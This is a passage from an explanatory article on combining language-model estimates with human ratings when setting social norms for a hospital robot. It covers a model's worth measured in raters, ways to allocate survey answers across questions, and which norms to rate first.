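*Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) reports a similar pattern for news headlines chosen to bring out bias. Simply averaging several models' answers could make the bias worse, but mixed groups of people and models were more accurate and less biased. Since the pattern appears in two different tasks, it probably isn't specific to the 555 scenarios.

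Asking people on a hospital ward for their own ratings is still better than asking them to guess everyone else's. If most nurses privately dislike a norm but think their colleagues support it, their guesses will be wrong in the same direction, and asking more nurses won't help. Their own ratings would reveal the dislike. Guesses may be more useful when the people concerned can't answer for themselves, as when nurses estimate what patients with advanced dementia would accept.

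### Another measure of a model's worth

The figure of seven raters comes from comparing a model's error with a human panel's. Huang and colleagues judge a model by how many simulated answers a researcher can average before the confidence interval around that average becomes misleadingly narrow. They compare the model to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside, and estimate how many people are in effect hidden in the model.

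For intervals that should miss the true value on at most 5% of questions, the researchers stop adding simulated answers before more than 2.5% of the intervals miss the human average. The limit is lower because the human average comes from a sample. When an interval misses the true value, the sample average is about equally likely to fall on either side of that value, but the interval is sure to miss the average too only if the average falls on the side away from the interval.

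Of the eight models they tested, GPT-4o did best on 385 questions about social opinions, where it was worth about 58 people. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to imitate students and their mistakes, every model was worth around 20 people or fewer. A model's worth on one subject is therefore a poor guide to its worth on another, so a designer can't assume that a model that imitates voters well will also imitate patients well.

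The 58 people are not comparable with the seven raters, so a designer shouldn't use 58 as k in the weighting formula. Huang and colleagues used intervals with a wide safety margin, which allows more simulated answers before a miss. On a scale from −1 to 1, their formula gives an interval for GPT-4o that extends at least 0.36 points on either side of the average. An ordinary 95% interval from 58 real people would extend at most 0.26 points. Their measure is better suited to comparing models or subjects.

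### Dividing raters among questions

Many surveys ask the same number of people every question. Ye and Yoganarasimhan show how to divide a fixed number of human answers more efficiently when model predictions are also available. For each question they calculate what they call rectification difficulty, the variance that remains in people's answers after the best possible use of the model's predictions. Writing this as A, the importance of the question as w and the cost of one answer as c, the number of people to ask is proportional to

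$$\sqrt{\frac{wA}{c}}$$

Suppose a designer has 90 answers to divide between two equally important norms, with difficulties of 4 and 1. Dividing them in proportion to the square roots of the difficulties, 2 and 1, gives the first norm 60 answers and the second 30. The two variances then add up to 4/60 + 1/30 = 0.100, which is 10% less than the 5/45 = 0.111 from an even split. If the second norm were four times as important as the first, the even split would be best.

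A new question's difficulty is unknown until people have answered it, so Ye and Yoganarasimhan predicted it from the wording, using a statistical model trained on other questions that had both human and model answers. The predicted and actual difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.73 on the 68 questions and 0.48 on the 133 political ones. Bad predictions lead researchers to assign people to the wrong questions, which reduces precision somewhat but doesn't bias the answers.

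Compared with a standard survey that put each question to the same number of people, the method reduced the mean squared error by 11.4% on the first set and 10.5% on the second. Most of the improvement came from varying the number of people asked each question. When that number was equal, correcting the averages with model predictions reduced the error by only 3.6% and 1.5%. A model may therefore be more useful for deciding how many people to ask each question than for correcting their answers.

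A robot designer may not have old surveys to learn from. A pilot with a few people per norm would give a rough idea of how much answers vary, and so would asking a model how much people will disagree. Ye and Yoganarasimhan also mention a follow-up method that estimates the difficulties as answers come in and uses those estimates to decide which questions later respondents get.

When the model supplies only one estimate per norm, the designer can adapt the rule by counting the model as extra raters. Suppose one norm is about human-like politeness and another is about where robots should park, and that the two are equally important and people disagree equally about both. If the model is worth seven raters on politeness and one on parking, the best way to divide 20 people is to assign seven to politeness and 13 to parking, which gives each norm the equivalent of 14 raters.

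### Which norms to rate first

These rules minimize the total error, but a designer cares most about errors that change what the robot does. People should rate a norm early if the model's estimates make the robot's decision close and the wrong decision would matter to somebody. The next table, which is invented, gives the difference between the model's ratings of the robot's two options and the chance that the model ranks them in the wrong order, assuming independent, normally distributed errors the size of GPT-4.5's.

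| Decision | Difference | Chance that people prefer the other option | Result of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chirp or stay silent in a corridor at night | 0.4 | 36% | Patients lose sleep |
| Wait to the left or the right of a door | 0.2 | 43% | Hardly anyone notices |
| Knock again or leave when nobody answers | 2.5 | 1% | A patient misses medication |
| Announce itself or burst in | 5.0 | Close to 0% | A patient gets a fright |

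The chirp should get human ratings first. The model's error is large enough that there is about a one in ten chance that people prefer the other option by a full point or more. Choosing the less popular option would do little harm if people's true averages differed by only 0.4 points. The side of the door is even less certain, but it can wait because little depends on it. Knocking again is worth a few ratings because an error, though unlikely, would have serious results.

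The formula also assumes that the model is equally reliable on every norm. A designer should move a norm up the list if two models give different estimates for it, if it depends on something particular to the ward, or if people may judge a robot differently from a person. Rules about entering bedrooms or moving walkers belong at the top no matter how certain the estimate is, because the people affected should have a say in them.

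Some raters should also rate norms picked at random. If people rate only the norms that look doubtful, the model will seem less accurate than it is on the rest of the list, and the designer won't know how far to trust the other estimates. Random checks can also reveal mistakes that nobody suspected, such as the models' low ratings for reading in class. If 2% of the estimates for 1,200 hospital items were badly wrong, a random tenth of the items would contain about two or three of the 24 bad ones. That would usually be enough to show that there are more, but people would have to rate the other 1,080 items to find them all.
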